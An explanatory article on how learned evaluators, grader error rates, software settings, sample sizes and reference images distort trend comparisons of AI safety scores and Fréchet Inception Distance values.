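# Comparing AI Safety Metrics over Time When the Evaluator Is a Learned Model

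## Learned evaluators and what a trend claim assumes

An AI safety metric is a number that describes how often or how badly an AI system does something its developers or users don't want. Examples include the share of its answers that are harmful and the average toxicity of the text it writes. People can label the outputs by hand, but often another trained model, called a *learned evaluator*, scores them. A *frozen evaluator* is a learned evaluator whose weights and settings stay the same from one measurement to the next.

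Developers and researchers use these metrics to make *trend claims*, statements that a property such as harmfulness rose or fell between model generations. A trend claim compares scores from two dates. If the evaluator changed in between, or if it makes more mistakes on the newer model's outputs than on the older model's, part of the difference between the scores can come from the evaluator rather than from a change in the property.

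### An image network, a toxicity classifier and a grader with a rubric

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to assess image generators. They passed 50,000 generated images and a *reference set* of real images through a *feature extractor*, a network that turns each image into numbers. For this they used Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network, and took the activity of its last pooling layer as the description of each image. FID is the distance between the two sets of descriptions, computed from their means and covariances, and a lower value means the generated images are closer to the real ones. FID measures image quality, not safety, but it is an old and closely studied example of a fixed learned evaluator.

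A toxicity classifier needs no reference set at scoring time. Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found 61 in which researchers had used it to evaluate language models. They also point out that the score has no fixed meaning. It is neither the probability that readers would object nor a measure of severity, and researchers in each study choose their own threshold for calling a text toxic.

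The most flexible kind of learned evaluator is a general-purpose language model with written scoring instructions. A language model or classifier that gives each response a score or label is a *grader*; many papers call it a judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built one to measure jailbreaks, which are prompts reworked to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The grader sees the forbidden request and the response. It records whether the model refused (0 or 1) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

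score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A compliant response with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but they invite others to run the rubric on any language model they choose. Two papers can therefore report StrongREJECT scores from different evaluators.

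The most obvious reason to use a learned evaluator is cost. Souly and colleagues spent their $2,500 budget paying five people to label 1,361 responses. With GPT-4o-mini, they could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts of their benchmark in about 15 minutes for less than $1. That is several thousand times cheaper per response, at 2024 prices. Learned evaluators can also work at large scale. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

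Human graders may also have to read distressing material. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, list protection from such material among the standard arguments for automating red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They want automation to support human red teamers, not replace them. The nearest evidence on how much protection people need comes from social media. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed two samples of content moderators and found that about 26% scored above the clinical cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. Their design cannot show that the material caused these symptoms, and they attribute much of the problem to working conditions.

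None of these reasons concerns accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either take the grader's output as the truth or patch it with rules of thumb. A trend claim can still be correct when the grader is inaccurate, as long as the grader's error stays the same over time. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy still shows correctly whether its owner has lost weight. That is why people who make trend claims treat the evaluator as an unchanging instrument.

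### Four things that can move a score

The reported rate of harmful answers may fall from one model generation to the next because the system changed, which is the trend claim. It may also fall because of a change in the evaluator, the reference data and test protocol, or the evaluator's error rate on the new outputs.

*Evaluator drift* is a change in the scores given to the same items because the evaluator changed, and it can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the effect of replacing one grader, Mistral-Small 3.1, with its successor, 3.2, while keeping the prompts and score threshold the same. Of the items in the top 30% under the old grader, 59% dropped out under the new one, which gave 93% of all items the same score. Those items were proposals under review, not possibly harmful answers, so the effect may not be as large for safety scores. Souly and colleagues report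 figures more directly relevant to safety. On their human-labelled responses, a simple search for refusal phrases scored 0.48 higher on average than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.16 lower. A team that switched from the phrase search to the moderation service between two model generations would have seen the average harm score fall by 0.64 on identical responses.

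The scores alone don't show whether the evaluator has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on the continuous monitoring of deployed systems, points out that a provider can update a grader without notice, so an alarm doesn't show whether the system or the grader changed. Human evaluators raise the same problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed 18 models whose weights had not changed, on a platform where visitors compare pairs of answers. For 17 of them, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose significantly, by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month across the models. The voters had become harder to please, but someone looking at the votes for any one of those 17 models could have concluded that the model had gotten worse.

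Reference data and protocol include everything other than the evaluator, such as the real images used to compute an FID value, the set of test prompts, the number of attempts per prompt, and the wording of the grader's instructions. A metric often keeps its name when these change slightly. The StrongREJECT prompt in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) instructs the grader to give the higher score when in doubt. The version in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) lacks this instruction and comes with a system instruction that forbids the grader to refuse the task.

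Finally, a grader's accuracy can change even when the grader itself is unchanged, because newer models write differently from the models used to check it. In a worked example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a grader that is three percentage points worse at recognising good outputs from the new system than from the old one makes a real gain of 2.0 points look like a loss of 0.25 points.

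An evaluator can be held fixed, at least for a while. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI-written medical summaries with the grader from HealthBench, a benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The grader was GPT-4.1 with the original prompt and settings. Before using it, the researchers reran it on HealthBench's file of physician-graded responses and got an agreement score of 0.707, close to the 0.709 that HealthBench's makers had reported. This is good evidence against evaluator drift, but it provides no evidence about GPT-4.1's accuracy on the output of newer systems, because the file contains only the old responses.

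### What a measured rate contains

For yes-or-no labels, simple algebra shows how these sources combine. Let *p* be the *prevalence*, the true share of outputs that are harmful. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader marks harmful, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it marks harmful. An output can end up with a "harmful" mark in two ways. It is harmful and the grader catches it, which happens for a share TPR × *p* of all outputs, or it is harmless and the grader flags it anyway, which happens for a share FPR × (1 − *p*). The measured rate *q* is the sum:

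q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% marks 90 of the harmful responses and 45 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate is 13.5%, while the true rate is 10%. If the true rate drops to 2% in the next model generation, the same grader marks 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate is then 6.7%, a fall of about half, although the true rate fell by four fifths.

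The direction, at least, came out right, and that holds generally. If TPR and FPR are the same on both occasions, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

q₂ − q₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (p₂ − p₁)

so any grader that flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones shrinks the true change without reversing it. In the example the factor is 0.85, and a true drop of 8 points appears as 6.8. But replace the grader by one with an FPR of 2% and leave the first model as it was. The measured rate goes from 13.5% to 10.8%, which looks like a fifth less harm, and not one response is different.

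Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect, and warn that some reported improvements may come from grader error. They show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader above, the measured rate equals the true rate at a prevalence of one third.

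Safety metrics mostly have low values, where false positives dominate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) considers a violation that occurs once in a thousand items. If a labeller wrongly flags even one clean item in a thousand, about half the items it flags will be innocent. The formula also puts a floor under the metric. As *p* approaches zero, *q* approaches the FPR, so a perfectly harmless model would still score 5% with the grader in the earlier example, and a series of ever safer models would appear to level off there. Someone who knows the TPR and FPR can solve the equation for *p*, but measuring those rates requires human labels.

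### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. They argue that a success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that people want to draw conclusions about that quantity. They give two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. It must make sense to compare the quantities behind the two rates ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They write mainly about comparing different systems or attacks, but the argument also applies to comparisons over time, because two generations of a model are two systems.

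Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of coherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, which had success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one, while for the second they drew only one response. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates measure different things, and Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A developer who raised the number of attempts per prompt between model generations would create the same mismatch, even with a perfect grader.

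A metric can be invalid because of its prompts, before the grader scores any response. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about forbidden political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case and clearly not in two, while the other seven were borderline. The reported success rates are therefore not simply rates of policy violation.

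Validity is easy to confuse with *reliability*. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a reliable test of a model as one that gives similar results across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts and random seeds. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure. Collecting more data reduces only the random part of the error. In the numerical case above, 1,000 responses give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either side of 13.5%, and 100,000 responses narrow it to about 0.2 points either side. Neither interval contains the true value of 10%, and the larger sample is more misleading because it makes the wrong figure look precise.

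A trend claim needs the kind of validity that psychologists call *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if people with the same true level of a trait have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems psychological tests designed for humans, treats this as necessary for valid comparison between populations. If the groups are two model generations and the scores are yes-or-no labels, invariance means TPR and FPR are the same for both generations.

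Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer has unknowingly trained the new version of a system on a benchmark's questions, its score on that benchmark is no longer comparable with the old version's. A team that wants to compare toxic speech in English and in French needs one definition of toxicity but two procedures, because a test written for one language will not work in the other.

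## How Fréchet Inception Distance is computed and how software and sample size change it

Two teams that score the same images can get FID values that differ by a factor of two or more, depending on the file formats, the resizing code, the copy of the network and the number of images they use. This happens even though Inception-v3, the network behind FID, should be easy to keep fixed. Anyone can download it, the official copy has a file name dated December 2015, and everything after the network is arithmetic.

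### The calculation

The calculation has four steps:

1. A program decodes each image file into pixel values and resizes the picture to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3.
2. The network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, its features. Near its end it produces 2,048 small maps of 8 × 8 values, and the program averages each map to one number.
3. For the real images and the generated images separately, the program computes the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The matrix holds about 2.1 million distinct numbers.
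4. The program puts the two means (μ) and the two covariance matrices (Σ) into the Fréchet formula, where r stands for real and g for generated:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term compares the spreads of the two sets of features. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula treats each set of features as if it came from a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, because a mean and a covariance describe such a distribution completely.

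With a single feature, the formula is (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated values have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1 and the standard deviations contribute (1 − 2)² = 1, so the distance is 2. Two distributions with equal standard deviations and means about 1.41 apart would also score 2. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, consider this a weakness of FID because it combines resemblance to the real images and variety among the generated ones into one value.

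### File formats and resizing

Saving images as JPEGs can change their FID score, because compression discards fine detail that people barely notice but that affects Inception-v3's output. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) tested this with photographs from FFHQ, a dataset of faces often used to test image generators. The photographs were saved at 256 × 256 pixels both as lossless PNG files and as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in the Python image library PIL. The FID between the two sets was about 21. StyleGAN2, a leading face generator at the time, scored around 3 on FFHQ, so by this measure its generated faces were much closer to the real photographs than the JPEG copies were. The paper also reports that recent methods typically differed by less than 1 point on FFHQ.

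Compression can also improve a score. The photographs in LSUN Churches, a collection of outdoor pictures of churches, are JPEG files of quality 75. A StyleGAN2 model trained on them scored 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved its output as PNG files. Compressing the same output at JPEG quality 87 improved the score by 13%, to 3.48. The model had apparently learned to imitate only some of the compression artefacts in its training pictures, and the JPEG compression added more.

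Resizing changes the score as well. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 299 replaces about 3.4 old pixels with one new pixel in each direction. Signal-processing textbooks recommend blurring the image first, over an area that grows with the reduction. If the blur is too narrow, fine patterns such as hair turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. The Python imaging library PIL widens the blur automatically. The resizing functions in the two common FID programs, one for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, kept it at a fixed width.

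Parmar and colleagues used three comparisons on FFHQ at full resolution to measure how the resizing function affects FID. First, they compared real photographs with the same photographs resized by another function. Second, they compared StyleGAN2 images resized by each function with real photographs resized by PIL's bicubic filter. Third, they compared generated and real images resized by the same function.

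| Resizing function | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, only generated images resized this way | StyleGAN2, both sets resized this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No filter | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The middle column shows the riskiest case, because one group may publish precomputed feature statistics for the real images and another may run its own software on its generated images. With mismatched filters, the FID of the same StyleGAN2 images rises from 2.98 to 7.45.

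When both sets go through the same function, the change is much smaller and varies with the subject of the images. Going from PIL's bicubic filter to TensorFlow's bilinear one lowers the score by 8% on FFHQ (from 2.98 to 2.75), 4% on dog pictures (from 20.16 to 19.45) and 12% on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art (from 65.32 to 57.45), so no single factor converts old values into new ones. The cruder filters lower the score without improving the images, which Parmar and colleagues read as a sign that careful filtering makes FID more sensitive to real differences.

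Resizing can also change how models rank. Parmar and colleagues scored successive checkpoints (saved stages of training) of a model that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, and the checkpoint that scored best with aliased resizing did not always score best with proper resizing. They found the same when they compared several methods trained on 2,000 FFHQ pictures.

Developers also resize their training pictures, which changes the generator. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels with four functions and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. With the same evaluation code throughout, the average FID ranged from 4.82 for the unfiltered version to 6.21 for PIL's bicubic filter. They guess that properly filtered pictures keep more detail and are therefore harder to imitate. Correcting the evaluator later cannot remove this difference, because the generators learned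 from different pictures.

Clean-FID is a library that resizes images with PIL's bicubic filter and includes feature statistics for common reference sets, computed the same way. It removes a source of disagreement between teams that adopt it, but it doesn't make their new values comparable with values from older code.

### Network weights

Inception-v3 is an architecture, and the major software frameworks each supply their own trained weights for it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored one StyleGAN2 face generator ten times with each of two sets of weights. The average FID was 5.30 with the official TensorFlow weights and 3.69 with the PyTorch weights, and the standard deviation was about 0.05 or less. For a cat generator, the values were 8.25 and 6.64.

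The gap is 1.61 in both cases, which is a 30% reduction for the faces and a 20% reduction for the cats. Two generators are too few to show whether a fixed difference, a fixed ratio or neither holds in general, so these results don't justify subtracting 1.61 from every older value. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend using the official TensorFlow network whenever values have to be comparable.

Both copies are frozen evaluators in the sense of the previous section. A developer who rewrote its evaluation code in PyTorch between two releases would still report a 1.6-point gain on identical images, which is more than the usual gap between competing methods on FFHQ. Freezing the weights only helps if every score in the time series is computed with the same frozen weights.

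### Why small samples give high values

The number of images matters more than most of the software choices. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator with different sample sizes, always with the TensorFlow weights:

| Real and generated images | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of each | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 of each | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 of each | 5.30 | 8.25 |
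| All real, 50,000 generated | 5.14 | 7.83 |

The values here are all too high, whereas ordinary sampling error would push some up and others down. Statisticians call such a systematic error *bias*. Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal it. For the faces, the score at 5,000 images was more than twice the score at 50,000, yet its standard deviation over ten evaluations was only 0.04.

Both terms of the formula make the distance too large when the sample is small. The sample mean of the generated features differs slightly from the true mean, and the formula squares this error, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With a fixed reference set, the expected value of the first term is too high by Tr(Σg)/N, where N is the number of generated images. The second term subtracts a square root. Suppose a true variance is 4 and a small sample gives 3 or 5 with equal probability. The estimates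 are right on average, but their square roots average 1.98 instead of 2, so the formula subtracts too little on average.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the general form. For a sample of N generated images, the expected value is

FID(N) ≈ FID(∞) + K/N

plus smaller terms that fall with 1/N². FID(∞) is the value for an unlimited number of generated images. The constant K depends on the generator, as the expression Tr(Σg)/N already suggests, because a generator with more varied features has a larger Σg and so a larger surplus.

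Using the same sample size for every generator therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking. In a hypothetical example, generator A has a true FID of 5.0 and K = 30,000, while generator B has a true FID of 4.8 and K = 35,000. With 10,000 images each, A scores 8.0 and B scores 8.3, so A looks better. With 50,000 images each, A scores 5.6 and B scores 5.5, which is the correct order. Their scores are equal at 25,000 images.

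Chong and Forsyth trained two models with the same architecture, an early design called DCGAN, and found that which one had the better FID depended on the sample size. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, had earlier constructed an example with 2,048 dimensions in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order. They warn that because repeated estimates vary little, people can mistake them for the true value.

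Chong and Forsyth conclude from such cases that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable. That is probably too strong for large samples. How often the order is wrong depends on how much K differs between the generators people compare, and the 2026 measurements below suggest that K differs rather little between good generators on one data set.

### Extrapolating to an unlimited sample

If the surplus shrinks in proportion to 1/N, one can estimate FID(∞) from a finite sample. Chong and Forsyth draw random subsets of different sizes from a pool of 50,000 generated images, compute 15 FID values, and fit a straight line to them against 1/N. The line's value at 1/N = 0 is the estimate. To test the method, they use 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and report that the predictions match the measured values very well.

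They also reduced how much the individual values varied. A generator starts each image from a list of random numbers, and they replaced these lists with points from a Sobol sequence, which cover the range more evenly. For StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, this cut the standard deviation over 50 runs from 0.041 to 0.035.

In the table of sample sizes, the face generator's FID is 8.31 at N = 10,000 (1/N = 0.0001) and 5.30 at N = 50,000 (1/N = 0.00002). A line through these points has a slope of (8.31 − 5.30) / 0.00008, or about 37,600, and its value at 1/N = 0 is 5.30 − 37,600 × 0.00002, or about 4.5. By this estimate, FID is about 0.75 too high even with the customary 50,000 images. The cat generator has a steeper slope of about 52,000 and an extrapolated value of 7.2.

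This is only an illustration, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues enlarged the real and generated sets together, whereas Chong and Forsyth kept the real images fixed. The slope therefore includes sampling error from both sets. The straight line is also only approximate. It predicts 12.1 for the faces at 5,000 images, but the measured value is 11.65, so the smaller terms matter at that size.

### Kernel Inception Distance

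A different way out is to replace the Fréchet formula by one without this bias. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which starts from the same 2,048 Inception features. It measures how similar two images x and y are by

k(x, y) = (x·y / 2048 + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of their features. The program then averages this similarity over all pairs of different generated images, over all pairs of different real images, and over all mixed pairs:

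KID = (average among generated) + (average among real) − 2 × (average between the two)

If the two sets come from the same source, all three averages have the same expected value, so the result is zero on average. The formula never compares an image with itself, and it contains no squares or square roots of estimated averages. The expected value is therefore the same for 1,000 images as for 50,000, and a particular estimate may fall slightly below zero. FID cannot fall below zero, so when the true distance is zero, any error in the estimate can only raise it. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

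They demonstrated the difference on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by comparing its training images with its test images. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance should be about zero. KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, but FID was still about 8.1 with all 10,000 test images. In another experiment, held-out real photographs of bedrooms scored an FID of 2.49 with 25,000 images. A perfect generator would have scored about the same, so the FID of successively better models would level off near that value, much as a harm rate levels off at the grader's false positive rate.

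Unlike FID, KID also does not assume that the features are normally distributed. Inception features are not, since they are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares pairs of images, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged it over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images. Chong and Forsyth suspect that KID's relatively high variance has kept it from wide use. KID and FID values are also on different scales, so switching a long-running FID series to KID requires rescoring the old models.

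KID solves only the sample-size problem, and it can be more sensitive than FID to how images are resized. In the resizing test on StyleGAN2 faces, Parmar and colleagues found that the mismatch between PIL's bicubic filter and TensorFlow's bilinear filter raised KID tenfold, from 0.00051 to 0.00512, and FID by a factor of two and a half.

### What better estimators can achieve

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, ask how many images any method needs for an accurate FID. They assume that the features are exactly normal and that the mean and covariance of the reference set are known, and they look at the worst case within fixed limits on the means and covariances. With d features and n generated images, the error of the standard formula grows like

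√(d/n) + d²/n

The first part of the error is random scatter, and the second is bias, most of which comes from the covariance. To keep the error below a fixed level, n has to grow in proportion to d². With Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation, the bias term becomes d³/n², and n has to grow only in proportion to d^1.5. Chen and colleagues give a method, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD), that removes the bias term altogether, so n has to grow only in proportion to d. They also prove that no method can do better, apart from constant factors.

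For 2,048 features, d² is about 4.2 million and d to the power 1.5 is about 93,000. Because the theorems leave out constant factors, these figures show how steeply the number of images each method needs rises with d, not the actual number needed.

RTD first uses part of the sample to make a rough estimate of the covariance matrix. It then writes the remaining error as a series of correction terms and estimates these from separate batches of images. Errors in separate batches are independent, so their products average to zero, which the squared error from a single batch would not. Chen and colleagues also extended the extrapolation method with VALE, an estimator that can fit a curve with a 1/N² term instead of a straight line and gives noisy values less weight.

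The proofs don't cover real Inception features, which aren't normally distributed, so the evidence for what happens in practice comes from an experiment. Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images from each of seven ImageNet generators of different types. They used 300,000 to estimate a reference value and split the rest into five blocks for testing. The table gives the average error over the seven generators for several sample sizes.

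| Method | 10,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 3.588 | 1.724 | 0.629 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| VALE with a 1/N² term | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| RTD | 101.592 | 0.490 | 0.079 |

With 50,000 images, RTD has about an eighth of the standard formula's error. With 10,000 it fails completely, probably because its guarantee depends on a good first estimate of the covariance, which a small sample can't provide. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD for the usual 50,000 images and VALE for smaller samples. VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as straight-line extrapolation with 50,000. All the calculations took about two seconds or less, so most of the computing time goes to generating the images.

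Nobody knows the true FID of these generators, and the reference values in the table come from running RTD on the 300,000 images, which could favour RTD. But RTD also had the smallest average error at 50,000 images when the reference values came from straight-line extrapolation (0.069, against 0.125 for extrapolation itself) or from the standard formula.

In the same experiment, the standard formula's error at 50,000 images averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of only 0.027 across the seven generators. Nearly all of the bias was therefore common to them and would cancel in a comparison. Two generators like these should be ranked correctly if their true scores differ by more than about 0.1. At 10,000 images the standard deviation was 0.134, so the difference would have to be several times larger. The experiment covered only seven strong generators on one data set, so its results may not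 hold for weak or unusual ones, and a long time series usually begins with weak ones.

Switching to a more accurate estimator can make new FID values incomparable with old ones. For the same 50,000 images, RTD or extrapolation gives a value about 0.6 lower than the standard formula. A team that adopts either method between two model generations must also recalculate the older model's value, or the change of method will look like progress.

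### Which published values belong on one time series

Parmar and colleagues report an FID of 2.98 for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, a year later, report 5.30. The two papers score separately trained generators, one at 1,024 pixels and one at 256, so a chart by year of publication would make StyleGAN2's faces seem to have become almost 80% worse. Researchers who can't rerun an older model often have to copy its published value, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that even small differences in protocol can then put models in the wrong order.

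Published FID values can be plotted in one series if they share the same reference images, image resolution, weights file, resizing code for both sets of images, file format, numbers of real and generated images, and estimator. The safest source is a single paper that scores all the models with the same code. Values from several papers can also be used if each paper reports these settings or names a library version that fixes them. A value reported only as "FID" doesn't belong in the series, because any one of the unreported settings could change it by more than the usual gap between methods.

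Even then, a small gap between two scores may be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.04 per evaluation, two scores of the same generator can differ by 0.1. Scores vary more when the same design is trained again. The standard deviation over Parmar and colleagues' three training runs was between 0.09 and 0.23.

When the settings differ, somebody has to recompute, and how much they can repair depends on what the older model's developers kept.

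| What survives of the older model | What one can still recompute | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| The published value | Nothing | Every setting |
| Mean and covariance of its features | The distance to another reference set processed in the same way | Sample size, weights, resizing, compression |
| Features of each generated image | Also KID, and FID for smaller or extrapolated samples | Weights, resizing, compression |
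| The generated images | Also the features, with other weights or resizing code | Compression and resizing before the images were saved |
| The generator | Every step from a fresh set of images onwards | Its training data and training |

A difference in sample size is the easiest to correct because it requires only stored features, while correcting a difference in weights or resizing requires the images. If the images were saved as JPEG files, the lost detail can't be recovered, and the best remaining option may be to compress the newer model's images in the same way and accept a comparison that holds only for compressed images.

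## How reference images and network features limit comparisons of Fréchet distances

Two teams can use the same software and sample size and get FID values that mean different things, because the score depends on which real images are in the reference set and which image properties affect the network's features. Both factors matter more now that FID values are very low. By 2026 the best image generators scored better than real photographs, and researchers had begun to train generators to minimize the distance directly.

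### Choosing and preparing the real images

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), an early paper on generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, reports that one model had an FID of 3.17 against the CIFAR-10 training images and 5.24 against the test images, which is 65% higher. Part of the gap probably comes from sample size, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 10,000 test images. Part may also come from the model having learned from the training images, because a generator that copied them would score very well against them.

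Comparing with the training set is standard, but not everyone has done it. Heusel and colleagues released precomputed feature statistics for five datasets. According to *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020), only some of these statistics include validation images, so some papers report a training FID and others a validation FID under the same name.

Many researchers reuse such files. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) takes its statistics for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and small versions of two other datasets from the code repositories of three earlier projects. Where no statistics were available, the researchers rebuilt the reference set to match an earlier paper's, image for image. This keeps the new scores comparable with the old ones but carries over any peculiarity of the old reference set.

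Cropping is one such peculiarity. Most ImageNet photographs aren't square, and *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) notes that papers often don't explain how they prepared them. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large new image collection with its own reference set, specifies cropping each image to a central square and then shrinking it with the bicubic filter of Pillow, the current version of PIL.

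The mix of subjects in the reference images also matters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, most of about equal size. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* used a reference set with exactly 100 images per class and drew 50,000 of those images for each comparison, instead of using all 1.3 million training images. Most FID values rose slightly, but no models changed rank.

Class balance among the generated images had a larger effect in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025). The researchers kept the reference statistics fixed and compared generating 50 images from every class with generating images for 50,000 randomly drawn class labels. Balanced classes lowered the FID of every model tested both ways. The researchers' own model went from 1.28 to 1.13, and the competing REPA-E went from 1.26 to 1.15. The new model therefore trails REPA-E by 0.02 with random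 labels but leads by 0.02 with balanced ones. Comparing the new model's balanced score with REPA-E's random one would inflate that lead to 0.13.

Even that 0.02 is doubtful. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred networks of one type on ImageNet. Retraining with a different random seed changed FID 3.2 times more than drawing new images from the same network. They advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, and 0.02 is just under 2% of these scores.

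The same change to a generator can improve FID with one reference set and worsen it with another. More sampling steps generally improve the individual images from a step-by-step generator. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID nevertheless got worse with more steps when the reference set was ImageNet, COCO or Flickr30K (the last two are collections of captioned photographs). FID improved with other reference sets, and improvement was more likely when the reference images lay close together in feature space.

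### Matching ImageNet classes without better pictures

Inception-v3 learned its features by sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes, and one simple calculation turns the features that FID uses into class scores. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of generated face images with the most influence on FID were mostly outside the face, where the network detected things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

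Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then asked how far FID would fall if the generated images merely had the same class profile as the real ones. They changed only which generated images they kept, not the StyleGAN2 generators. In the first experiment, they recorded Inception's top class for each of 50,000 real images and kept the same number of generated images in each class.

In the second experiment, they generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images with probabilities given by the weights. As a check, they computed the Fréchet distance with CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions rather than to sort them into ImageNet classes.

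| Images | FID, random selection | FID, top classes matched | FID, weighted selection | CLIP distance, random | CLIP distance, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

The weighted selection cut FID by 42% to 72% but the CLIP distance by only 4% to 11%. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the pictures, and images with very high and very low weights contained visible faults about equally often. The CLIP results are consistent with a small real gain, but not with one close to a 66% improvement in faces. Kernel Inception Distance uses the same features as FID, so its drop was just as misleading.

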